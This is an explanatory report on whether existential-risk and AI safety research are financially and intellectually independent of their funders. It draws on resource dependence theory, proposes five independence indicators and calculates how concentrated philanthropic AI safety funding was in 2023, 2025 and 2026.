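# Measuring the financial and intellectual independence of existential-risk and AI safety research

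## The two fields and the people who pay for them

Existential-risk studies is the academic study of human extinction and worldwide catastrophe from every source, from asteroids to engineered viruses. AI safety research is technical and policy research on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The founding institutes of both fields opened between 2000 and 2014, and the fields grew largely on gifts from a few wealthy donors, several of whom share a moral outlook with the researchers they support. Critics, among them Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked in the field, argue that this arrangement limits what researchers can ask and conclude. Their complaint depends on the factual question of whether these fields could continue without these donors' money, and disagree with the donors, if they had to.

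### What the fields study

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of comparable severity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) quotes his definition of it as an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as examples in which people survive.

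A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious loss of well-being for a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity survives. On most accounts, existential risks are the extreme cases of these. Nobody has settled how large the share must be. Sundaram and Mani list a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, from a book by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković; one of 10% of the world's population, from the Global Challenges Foundation; and one of 25%, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, from Kemp and colleagues. The choice changes which events count. By the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of everyone then alive, which is ten times the threshold of 10 million deaths but about half of the 10% threshold.

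The size of the field moves with definitions too. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every document that mentions either term, and got 3,437 results, of which they kept 1,105 after removing irrelevant and poorly connected ones. On their count the literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Sundaram and Mani searched the commercial database Scopus and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". They also warn that much of the field's output appears in reports, shared documents and online forums, where no such search would find it. (Sundaram is an author of both reviews, and works at one of the institutes that they describe. Most of what exists on the field's history and size comes from its own members.)

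AI safety research is less clearly defined. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter on the field's donors and organisations, Campos and Schiff describe technical work on making AI systems robust, secure and interpretable (meaning that people can work out why a system does what it does), along with policy work on matters such as independent audits and export controls. They distinguish this work from AI ethics, which has focused mostly on bias, transparency and the distribution of power, but they concede that the distinction oversimplifies, because people in both fields study privacy, manipulation and misinformation. Any figure for the number of people or amount of money in AI safety therefore needs a definition of the field, which is large and well funded if it includes every paper on reliable machine learning, but small if it includes only work on catastrophe.

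The two fields overlap heavily. AI is the largest topic in the literature that Jehn and colleagues mapped, with climate change a close second. They attribute the close ties between the AI papers and the field's founding texts to the early scholars' particular interest in advanced AI. A political scientist at a risk centre who writes about AI treaties belongs to both fields. A volcanologist who studies eruptions near shipping lanes belongs only to existential-risk studies, while an engineer who tests whether a chatbot deceives its users works in AI safety but may never have used the phrase "existential risk".

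The two fields differ most clearly in who employs their researchers. Existential-risk researchers work mostly at small university centres and non-profit organisations. Some AI safety researchers do too, but others work in large teams at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies can pay far higher wages, and their staff can study models and internal information that outsiders do not have. Many of the non-profits depend on philanthropy to pay their staff, while the company teams do not.

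### How the fields began

Worry about human extinction is older than either field. Sundaram and Mani follow an account by Beard and Torres, who trace this worry to "concerned scientists" such as Einstein, Szilard and Oppenheimer, whose discipline had made the atomic bomb possible. Those scientists wrote mostly to warn politicians and the public, and the institutions that came from their efforts, such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, were more campaigning bodies than research centres.

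The research institutes came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first, the Singularity Institute for AI (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system more capable than humans at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute turned to the dangers of such a system in 2005, after its staff came to think that a superintelligence might do great harm or even cause extinction. A small group of private donors, chiefly the investor Peter Thiel, paid for the work.

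In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed that scholars study all threats to humanity's survival as a single subject. In 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2011. In 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

These organisations were tiny. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief survey by Open Philanthropy, lists seven groups with a general interest in such risks and puts their combined budgets at a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, each spent about $1.1 million. The Cambridge centre had one employee and a board of directors. Open Philanthropy would soon become the largest funder of AI safety.

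The scale of funding changed in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, about nine times what either of the two largest groups had been spending in a year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began to fund AI safety at about the same time. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates the start to 2015, while Campos and Schiff date the AI programme of Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's chief executive, to 2016. The programme soon became the main source of grants in the field. It paid for courses, fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, and for the running costs of older ones, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Within a few years, a small institute that in 2014 had to persuade a handful of individuals that its subject was worthwhile could apply to a professional grantmaker with a programme for that subject,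 though there was only one of that size.

Researchers were meanwhile moving into companies. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's safety team at different times, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that brought the subject into mainstream academic research. Both later left OpenAI, Amodei to start Anthropic, a competing AI company, and Christiano to start the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

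OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI risk had become an ordinary political issue. In 2023 the chief executives of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Campos and Schiff, funders and researchers moved much of their effort from technical work to policy as a result, and a surge of commercial investment shifted power from universities and non-profits to companies. AI safety research grew much larger, while the philanthropists who had built it became less central to AI as a whole.

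### The main funders

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Coefficient Giving chooses and manages most of the grants that the couple pay for. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and took its present name in November 2025. For most of its history its staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The new name is meant to show that it wants to serve many donors, and money from outside donors has grown. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that these donors have given mostly to global health, so the change of name has probably altered less for AI safety grantees than it might seem to.

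Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its organisers, who call it a "virtual fund", collect applications and run an evaluation, and donors then decide what to pay for. The fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that had received the money from Tallinn. Anyone who read the accounts without knowing this would have taken the Initiative for an independent backer.

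The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluation method gives people in the field much of the choice over grants but leaves the final decision to the donor. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each evaluator (the fund's word is "Recommender") states how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, for every level of funding. The donor states in the same way how much he values deferring to each evaluator. Software combines the two sets of figures into recommended grants, which the donor can adjust before they become final. In 2025 there were twelve evaluators, and Tallinn was the only donor. The evaluators included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, though they sat on a different panel from the one that recommended nearly all of MIRI's own grant.

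Other donors have joined some rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) names the Future of Life Institute as Tallinn's co-funder in the second half of that year. Many entries in the list of grants for 2026 name both Tallinn and Moskovitz. An organisation with such an entry can truthfully report two major donors, but both relied on the same application and the same round of evaluation, so it could lose both if it did poorly there.

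Two smaller funders appear repeatedly in the fields' accounts. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from supporters of effective altruism and spends them mostly on small grants to individuals and new projects. The Future of Life Institute receives large gifts, makes its own grants, and campaigns on AI policy.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Its members compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects, how little attention it gets and how much extra money would help. Extinction tends to rank high, for a reason the philosopher Derek Parfit gave in 1984. He argued that the difference between a war that kills everyone and a war that kills 99% of humanity is far greater than the difference between the lesser war and peace, because only extinction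 also prevents all the generations that could have followed. For people who accept this argument, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction can be worth more than a large and certain benefit to people alive now. Many people do not accept it, including some who think that preventing future people from existing harms nobody.

The effective altruism movement connects the donors with the researchers. The philosopher Peter Singer's book on giving, *The Life You Can Save*, inspired Moskovitz and Tuna, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. Their money has since supported the effective altruism community, alongside AI safety and other causes. Members of that community take advice on which careers do the most good. Some choose AI safety, and many of those then apply for grants from funders who hold similar views. Campos and Schiff also describe a second source of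 recruits and ideas, the "rationalist" community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the LessWrong website. They report Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

This common background makes influence hard to detect. If a researcher and her funder both think AI is the greatest danger of the century, she may think so because her grant depends on it, or she may have chosen her career because she already believed it and then found a funder who agreed. Her published work would look the same in either case. Not everyone in the field shares this background, however. As existential-risk studies has spread into food security, climate science and public health, it has drawn in people with no link to the movement.

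### Financial and intellectual independence

Financial independence is a field's ability to continue its work if any one funder withdraws. Intellectual independence is its ability to choose questions, judge work and publish conclusions by its own standards, including conclusions that its funders dislike. Financial independence helps intellectual independence, since a researcher with a second source of income risks less by displeasing the first funder, but a field can have either one without the other.

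The AI Safety Fund, a research fund that started in late 2023 with over $10 million, has several sources of money, but this does not guarantee intellectual freedom. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the AI companies' joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, names eight backers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three philanthropic organisations and Jaan Tallinn. If no single backer supplied most of the money, the fund could lose any one of them and continue. But four of the eight build the kind of models that the fund pays researchers to evaluate. This does not show that a company has ever blocked an awkward finding, but having many backers does not rule out the possibility.

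A dispute over OpenAI, by contrast, shows open disagreement within a community that depended on one funder. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Some people in the AI safety community, where Open Philanthropy was by then the main grantmaker, argued that the grant had helped OpenAI accelerate AI progress and so increased the danger that the funder meant to reduce. Defenders replied that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money a little later or from somebody else, and that Open Philanthropy may have gained a say in how the company approached safety. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant. People in the field were willing to argue over one of their main funder's most consequential decisions, but it is harder to say how much courage this took. Critics who never needed a grant risked very little. A fair test would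 compare how later grant applications fared for critics who did need funding and for colleagues who had kept quiet.

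## Turning independence into indicators

Nobody can observe a field's independence directly. An outsider can count grants, jobs, journals and students, but needs a reason to treat any of these counts as a sign of independence. Sociologists of organisations have asked what gives funders power over the people they fund. Sociologists of science have asked who judges researchers' work, who decides whether they get jobs, and how jobs in a new field come to exist.

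### Who has power over whom

Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to a relationship, so it makes little sense to call a foundation powerful without saying over whom. In his theory, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something B can provide, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, give the example of a professor who wants research money and a foundation that has it. If no other foundation pays for her subject, this one has great power over her, and it loses much of that power when a second one opens a programme. Emerson adds that what A would give up by switching also matters, so a second funder who would require her to change topic is a poor alternative.

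Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, built a theory of organisations on this idea, known as resource dependence theory. As Jaquette sets it out, one organisation's dependence on another rests on three factors:

- **Importance.** This covers both the resource's share of everything the organisation takes in and whether the organisation could keep working without it.
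- **Discretion.** The supplier must be free to decide who gets the resource. Every organisation needs electricity, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it.
- **Alternatives.** Dependence is greater when few other suppliers exist.

Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out that a resource can be a tiny part of what an organisation needs and still be critical, if the organisation would fail without it. Suppose a research centre tests unreleased AI models, and a company gives it free access to those models, worth 3% of the centre's income. The company would appear near the bottom of a table of the centre's income, yet the centre could not do its main work if the company withdrew that access.

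Scholars disagree about how well the theory holds up. Nienhüser judged it empirically well confirmed, but Wry and colleagues (2013) complained in *More than a Metaphor* that scholars mostly use it as an appealing image. Its weak point for measuring independence, which Nienhüser concedes, is that Pfeffer and Salancik list many ways an organisation can respond to a powerful supplier, from obedience to concealment, but do not systematically specify when it will choose each one. Concentrated funding is therefore good evidence that a funder could influence a field, but much weaker evidence that it does.

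Emerson defined power as the resistance that one party could overcome in the other. This power shows only when the stronger party demands something the weaker one does not want to do, so a funder who has never interfered may still be powerful. Emerson also thought that weaker parties often change their values so that compliance stops hurting, which makes influence even harder to measure. A researcher may come to share her funder's view in this way without either of them noticing, and then there is no resistance left to overcome.

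Donors also depend on grantees. A donor who wants less risk from AI needs people who can do the research, and if there are few of them, they have some power over her. When one large donor funds many small grantees, the donor usually has more power, because if a relationship breaks down she loses one project among many, while the grantee loses the funding for its payroll. But counting a grantee's funders ignores the donor's needs, so it overstates the power of a donor who cannot replace that grantee.

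### Who judges the work

A researcher with a secure income can still lack autonomy if outsiders decide whether her work is any good. *Rethinking the Concept of Autonomy for the Sociology of Symbolic Goods* (Sapiro, 2019) warns that "autonomy" has several meanings in the social sciences. The one that matters here comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose *La spécificité du champ scientifique* (1975) treated science as a "field", an arena in which researchers struggle for recognition. Bourdieu argued that as a science builds up its own resources and becomes more autonomous, the recognition that counts comes increasingly from other scientists, who are also competitors. His later book, *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, explains that this is healthy because competitors are the most competent critics and the most inclined to criticise. Work that satisfies them has passed a hard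 test, which a report whose most important reader is a grant officer may not have faced.

The British sociologist Richard Whitley connected this judgement to employment. His *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* describes modern sciences as "reputational work organizations", in which researchers work to earn a reputation among colleagues. In a science that controls its own affairs, that reputation gets them jobs and resources. If a grantmaker's opinion gets people jobs instead, colleagues have lost part of their control over the field, even if every paper still goes through peer review.

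The share of a field's citations that stay within the field is of little use as an indicator of independence, although a self-governing field might be expected to rely on its own literature. *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading* (2012) calculated this share for 221 fields in 2009 and found a mean of 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.10. According to the study, new fields draw heavily on older ones, as do small fields that lie between larger ones. Existential-risk studies fits both descriptions, so a low share would be normal whoever funded it. A high share might only mean that its members don't read work from other fields.

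### How new fields get posts and students

Good ideas are not enough to start a discipline. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) argued that experimental psychology first grew in Germany because of jobs, since its ideas were already available in several countries. Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist, took a post in philosophy and brought laboratory methods with him, and the combination gave younger people a new occupation to enter. Historians have criticized the details of this account, but Wundt's career still shows how one secure post can help a subject spread. According to Perlego's *Wilhelm Wundt*, he supervised nearly 200 doctoral theses over about four decades, many by foreigners who took the subject home with them.

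Frickel and Gross (2005) generalised from many such cases in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. In their view, a new intellectual movement behaves somewhat like a political one. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get key resources, such as funding and employment, and have places to meet potential recruits over a long period. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, adds from it that money and opportunities to publish are the fundamental resources, and that members must eventually hold secure academic posts. Leaders of AI safety knew this theory by 2014, when MIRI's website published Muehlhauser's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview in which Frickel compared the theory to a recipe for experts who want to change the direction of their field.

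But Frickel and Gross set out to explain why movements succeed, and a movement can succeed on one donor's money. Patronage is common at the start. Mills's *Difficult Folk?* describes how a few highly ambitious people created British social anthropology while depending on institutional patrons. Independence depends on whether the posts, journals and students would remain if the patron left.

### Five indicators

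These theories lead to five indicators. In the table, "main funders" means the few donors who supply most of a field's money. Whoever does the counting must name them in advance.

| Indicator | Unit counted | Numerator | Denominator | Sign of more independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of funding | A dollar received in one year, credited to its original donor | Each donor's dollars | All the field's dollars | Smaller, more even shares |
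| Permanent posts | A full-time research job | Tenured or open-ended jobs on an institution's core budget | All research jobs in the field | Higher share |
| Journals and societies | A research publication | Publications that passed review by editors and referees whom the main funders neither pay nor appoint | All the field's research publications | Higher share |
| Doctoral training | A doctoral student | Students whose stipends come from anyone except the main funders | All the field's doctoral students | Higher share |
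| Funder influence on content | A study on a question where the funder has a known view | Studies that contradict the view | All studies on that question, counted separately for authors with and without the funder's money | Smaller gap between the two shares |

Funding concentration reflects two of Pfeffer and Salancik's factors, the size of a supplier's contribution and, more roughly, the alternatives to it. The usual measure is the concentration index, the sum of the squares of the donors' shares. Because the index includes only current donors, a field with one donor and several others ready to step in is safer than its index suggests, but nobody can count those potential donors. For a single organisation, the corresponding measure is the dependence ratio, the share of its income from its largest funder.

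The permanent-posts indicator measures how much discretion donors keep. A donor can decline to renew a grant but cannot dismiss a tenured professor, and a donor who has endowed a chair has given up most of the power that came with the money. A job must meet both conditions in the table to count, because many contracts are open-ended on paper but end when the grant does.

Bourdieu's argument about peers justifies counting publications by who reviewed them. A learned society needs a different indicator, since it can hold elections and still depend on a single gift. The simplest is the share of its income from members' dues, subscriptions and conference fees, with a higher share meaning more independence.

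The case for counting doctoral students comes partly from Ben-David and Collins and partly from Pfeffer and Salancik's view that outside control works largely through the choice of an organisation's leaders. They thought this happens because people with power prefer candidates who will maintain it and who resemble them. Something similar could happen in a research field. A donor who chooses most of the doctoral fellows also chooses many of the people who will referee papers and sit on hiring committees fifteen years later, and could influence the field this way without telling any of them what to think.

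Influence on content is the hardest of the five to measure. Suppose that a funder believes AI systems will soon be very dangerous. Of 50 studies by its grantees on that question, 10 disagree (20%), and of 100 studies by other researchers, 30 disagree (30%). The gap of 10 percentage points alone does not show how much is due to the money and how much to an outlook that the funder and its grantees already shared. A gap of zero would not rule out influence either, because the comparison omits studies that nobody carried out. Hess, in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, uses the term "undone science" for research that could bring significant public benefit but that funders systematically neglect.

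### Where the field ends

Each of these fractions has the field in its denominator, so each result depends on who counts as a member. If a donor gives $40 million of the $50 million that research on catastrophic risks from AI receives each year, the donor's share is 80%. Widening the definition to include another $150 million a year of general work on reliable machine learning, none of which this donor supports, lowers the share to 20%, although no researcher's funding has changed. Critics of the field will find the narrow definition more natural, while its defenders will prefer the wide one.

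No neutral expert can settle what counts as AI safety research, because even the boundary of science as a whole is open to argument. Gieryn (1983) reviewed attempts to separate science from everything else and concluded that they had failed. He used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to draw such lines, often in ways that serve their own interests.

A badly drawn boundary can also create a false pattern. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competing companies shared board members more often in some industries than in others, depending on how concentrated the industry was. But Davis and Cobb (2009) point out in *Resource Dependence Theory* that American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914, and they found no true cases among individual firms. The pattern probably came from the official list of industries, whose code 28, "Chemicals", put the drug company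 Merck together with makers of soap, perfume and paint. Directors who sat on the boards of two unrelated firms therefore looked like links between competitors.

The best protection is to fix the field's boundary before looking at the results, use the same boundary in the numerator and denominator, and publish figures for both a narrow and a wide boundary. If the field looks dependent under both, the finding is fairly safe. If the answer changes, it depends on the choice of boundary, and readers should know that.

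### What averages hide

Funding can look diverse across a field even when every institute depends on a single donor. If ten institutes have equal budgets and a different donor fully funds each one, each donor supplies only 10% of the field's money. But each director has as much reason to avoid offending their institute's donor as if there were no others.

Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy, which means assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members. Davis and Cobb illustrate it with W. S. Robinson's finding that American states with a larger share of immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. The remedy is to report dependence ratios for individual organisations alongside the figure for the whole field, and to state how many organisations have ratios close to 100%.

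### Gaming the numbers

Any of these figures can improve without the organisation becoming more independent. Suppose one donor gives $2 million to each of four funds, and each fund passes its $2 million on to the same institute. The institute's accounts show four funders with 25% each, but its true dependence ratio is 100%. Donors often route money this way for innocent reasons, such as taxes or shared administration, but the figures are misleading either way. The table therefore credits each dollar to its original donor, though few organisations publish enough for an outsider to trace every dollar.

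The other counts have loopholes too. A centre can rename its grant-funded jobs "permanent", and a group of grantees can start a journal and review one another's papers. Nienhüser writes that Pfeffer and Salancik expected organisations to treat powerful outsiders this way, by creating the illusion of having met a demand or by setting the criteria that define success. They had suppliers of resources in mind, but an organisation could use the same methods on anyone who measures its independence. Counts that rest on outside records, such as a university's payroll or a donor's list of grants, are harder to manipulate than counts that organisations report themselves.

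### Independent of donors, obedient to colleagues

A field could score well on all five indicators without any gaming and still have few people who say anything unexpected. Tenure protects a professor from donors, but it does little to help an unorthodox paper get past referees or an unorthodox student get a job. Bourdieu observes in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* that strategies which accept the established scientific order suit the people who hold power within the field, and he did not think autonomy made scientists free thinkers. Whitley (1977), in *Changes in the social and intellectual organisation of the sciences*, adds that the circumstances in which a science becomes institutionalised may favour some theoretical ideals over others. The people who get the first permanent posts can make their own preferences the norm.

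Counts of posts and journals are therefore weak evidence of the variety of ideas in a field. Leydesdorff (2009), in *Scientific Communication and Cognitive Codification*, argues more generally that the content of knowledge varies between sciences independently of their social organisation, and that understanding a science requires studying both. A score for existential-risk studies, whether low or as high as an old discipline's, would not prove whether its members think freely.

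### One score or five

Administrators like single numbers, and there is a reasonable argument for combining the indicators into one, because someone with five results can quote the most convenient and omit the rest. Combining them requires putting them on a common scale and deciding how much each should count. The following scores for two invented fields run from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence).

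| Indicator | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of funding | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Permanent posts | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Journals and societies | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Doctoral training | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Freedom from funder influence on content | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **0.48** | **0.52** |
| **Total, half the weight on funding** | **0.60** | **0.40** |

If all five indicators have equal weight, Field B comes out ahead. If funding counts for half and the other four share the rest equally, Field A wins easily. The order changes when the weight on funding passes 25%, so weights of 20% and 30%, which both sound reasonable, give opposite results.

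The theories do not supply the right weights. Emerson said only that dependence rises with need and falls with alternatives, and he left exactly how the two combine to later research. He also saw no reason why several measures of one concept should agree. Scholars who measure interdisciplinarity have had the same trouble. *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures* (2018) notes that they have proposed many indicators but seldom checked whether these agree, and cites an earlier conclusion that different indicators may capture different understandings of the concept.

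A weighted total also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which real institutions often cannot do. If Field B's main donor left, its good journals would not cover the lost salaries. Its tenured staff would stay, but most of its project staff would probably go. Field A could lose any one donor without much harm, but it has so few permanent posts that its researchers must keep satisfying funders every year. The totals of 0.48 and 0.52 don't show these differences, so a profile of the five results is more informative than their sum. *Assessing Educational Research* (2014) likewise describes a varied field through separate indicators, because the existing data could not support more complex ones. Publishing all five results every time, with the boundary that produced them and a statement of which data are missing, is enough to address the worry about selective quotation.

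## How concentrated the philanthropic funding is

Funding is the easiest of the five indicators to calculate, because most large donors to AI safety research publish at least some of their grants. The totals are rough, but by most counts since 2023, one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has supplied more than half of the philanthropic money. The calculations below cover only AI safety, because grants to existential-risk studies outside AI are part of broader programmes on catastrophic risk.

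### The measures

A funder's share is the amount it gives in a year divided by the total from all funders. The largest funder's share is the simplest measure of concentration, but it doesn't show how the rest is split among other funders. If one foundation gives half the money, the other half could come from one other foundation or from a hundred small donors.

The concentration index uses every share. If s₁ is the first funder's share, s₂ the second's, and so on, then:

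Concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Effective number of funders = 1 ÷ concentration index

The Herfindahl index is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders. Four funders with 25% each have an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the effective number is 4. If one of them gives 70% and the other three give 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number is only 1.9.

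Squaring shrinks small shares, so the largest funder dominates the result. The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ s₁². Once one funder supplies 70% of the money, a field has at most two effective funders, even if a thousand others share the remainder. A long list of donors therefore proves very little. When the funding platform Manifund launched Trace, its database of AI safety grants, in August 2026, the database already covered over 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. (It is also a poor basis for an index. Manifund warns that software assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses for funders who report nothing.)

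An organisation's dependence ratio is its income from its largest funder divided by its total income over the same period. Calculating it requires the organisation's accounts, which are harder to find than donors' lists of grants.

### The field in 2023

Three funders dominated the public grant records for 2023. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million. Together they gave $80.3 million, and the index is:

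(46 ÷ 80.3)² + (30 ÷ 80.3)² + (4.3 ÷ 80.3)² = 0.328 + 0.140 + 0.003 = 0.47

That is 2.1 effective funders, with 57% of the money coming from the largest.

The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year and granted $6.67 million across all its causes, so some of its grants passed on Open Philanthropy's money. If its AI safety grants drew on that money in the same proportion, about $2 million of the $4.3 million, or nearly half, should be counted as Open Philanthropy's. The shares then become 60%, 37% and 3%, the index rises to 0.50, and the effective number of funders falls to 2.0. The correction is small because the fund provided a small part of the total.

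### Coefficient Giving's growth

Spending has grown so much since 2023 that figures from that year are out of date. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety grants at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 of them. The 2024 figure covers only technical research, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimate of the funder's AI safety spending in 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, although both are $46 million. On a broader definition, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024.

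| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety grants | $46m | $157m | – |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Public list for its main AI fund | – | $324m | $241m by 1 November |
| Public lists for that fund and its general catastrophic-risk fund | – | $409m | $287m by 1 November |

The broader totals come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 announcement, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which also reports that the funder committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025. The public lists lag far behind and omit most of the money for 2026. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), they leave out a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and one of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical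 AI safety lab.

### The index for 2025 and 2026

The Manifund bulletin has the most complete set of totals for other funders, in millions of dollars. Its compiler calls many of them best guesses, and Manifund is one of the funders.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
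| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

By this calculation, Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the money in 2025, the concentration index was 0.54, and there were 1.8 effective funders. Coefficient Giving's total includes the fund for general catastrophic risks, which supports some work outside AI. Excluding that fund lowers the total to $324 million and raises the effective number of funders to 2.1.

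These results look similar to the 2023 result, but they include more funders. Among the original three, the effective number of funders fell from 2.1 to 1.2, or to 1.4 if only Coefficient Giving's technical grants count. Jaan Tallinn's fund gave about as much as before, while Coefficient Giving multiplied its spending and the Long-Term Future Fund's giving fell almost to nothing. Money from other organisations, chiefly Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, kept the overall effective number near two.

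Crediting each dollar to its original donor could change the 2025 result more. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion that year across all its causes, and over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures. If a fifth of its AI safety funding came from many such donors, the effective number would be 2.8. It is unclear how much of the outside money went to AI safety, so the effective number could be close to 1.8 or well above it.

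The 2026 forecasts imply a more diverse field, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to 54%, the index falling to 0.33, and the effective number rising to 3.0. But Moskovitz also funds $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year, and he planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund with a similar method. Counting both sums under Moskovitz, and the $10 million from Tallinn in Lightcone Commons under Tallinn, lowers the effective number to 2.9.

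The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, matters far more. Its expected $250 million is the largest new contribution in the table. If it is excluded and Moskovitz's gifts stay in his column, there are 2.3 effective funders. Much of the apparent progress since 2025 therefore depends on a foundation whose wealth comes from one of the companies that AI safety researchers study. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

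| Calculation | Largest share | Index | Effective funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, three main funders | 57% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2023, pass-through money reassigned | 60% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2025, all funders with a figure | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, without the general catastrophic-risk fund | 67% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 2026, forecasts | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, Moskovitz's and Tallinn's other gifts reassigned | 56% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
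| 2026, the same without the OpenAI Foundation | 65% | 0.44 | 2.3 |

Several of the figures behind the forecasts are uncertain. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled Longview's apparent growth over half a year, which gave roughly $350 million for 2026, compared with $200 million in the November edition. With the higher figure, the basic forecast gives 3.3 effective funders. Coefficient Giving expected in a job advertisement to give about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together, but its September announcement gives over $1 billion for AI work alone, with another $150 million already committed to biosecurity. The September announcement is the better guide because it is later and more specific.

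Multi-year grants also distort any annual index. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended the Redwood grant over two years and a $68 million grant over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Together, the grants add about $138 million to the total for the year they were committed, but the two organisations would spend only about $58 million of it in the first year if they spent it evenly. A fair comparison would spread every funder's grants over their terms, but most funders do not publish those terms.

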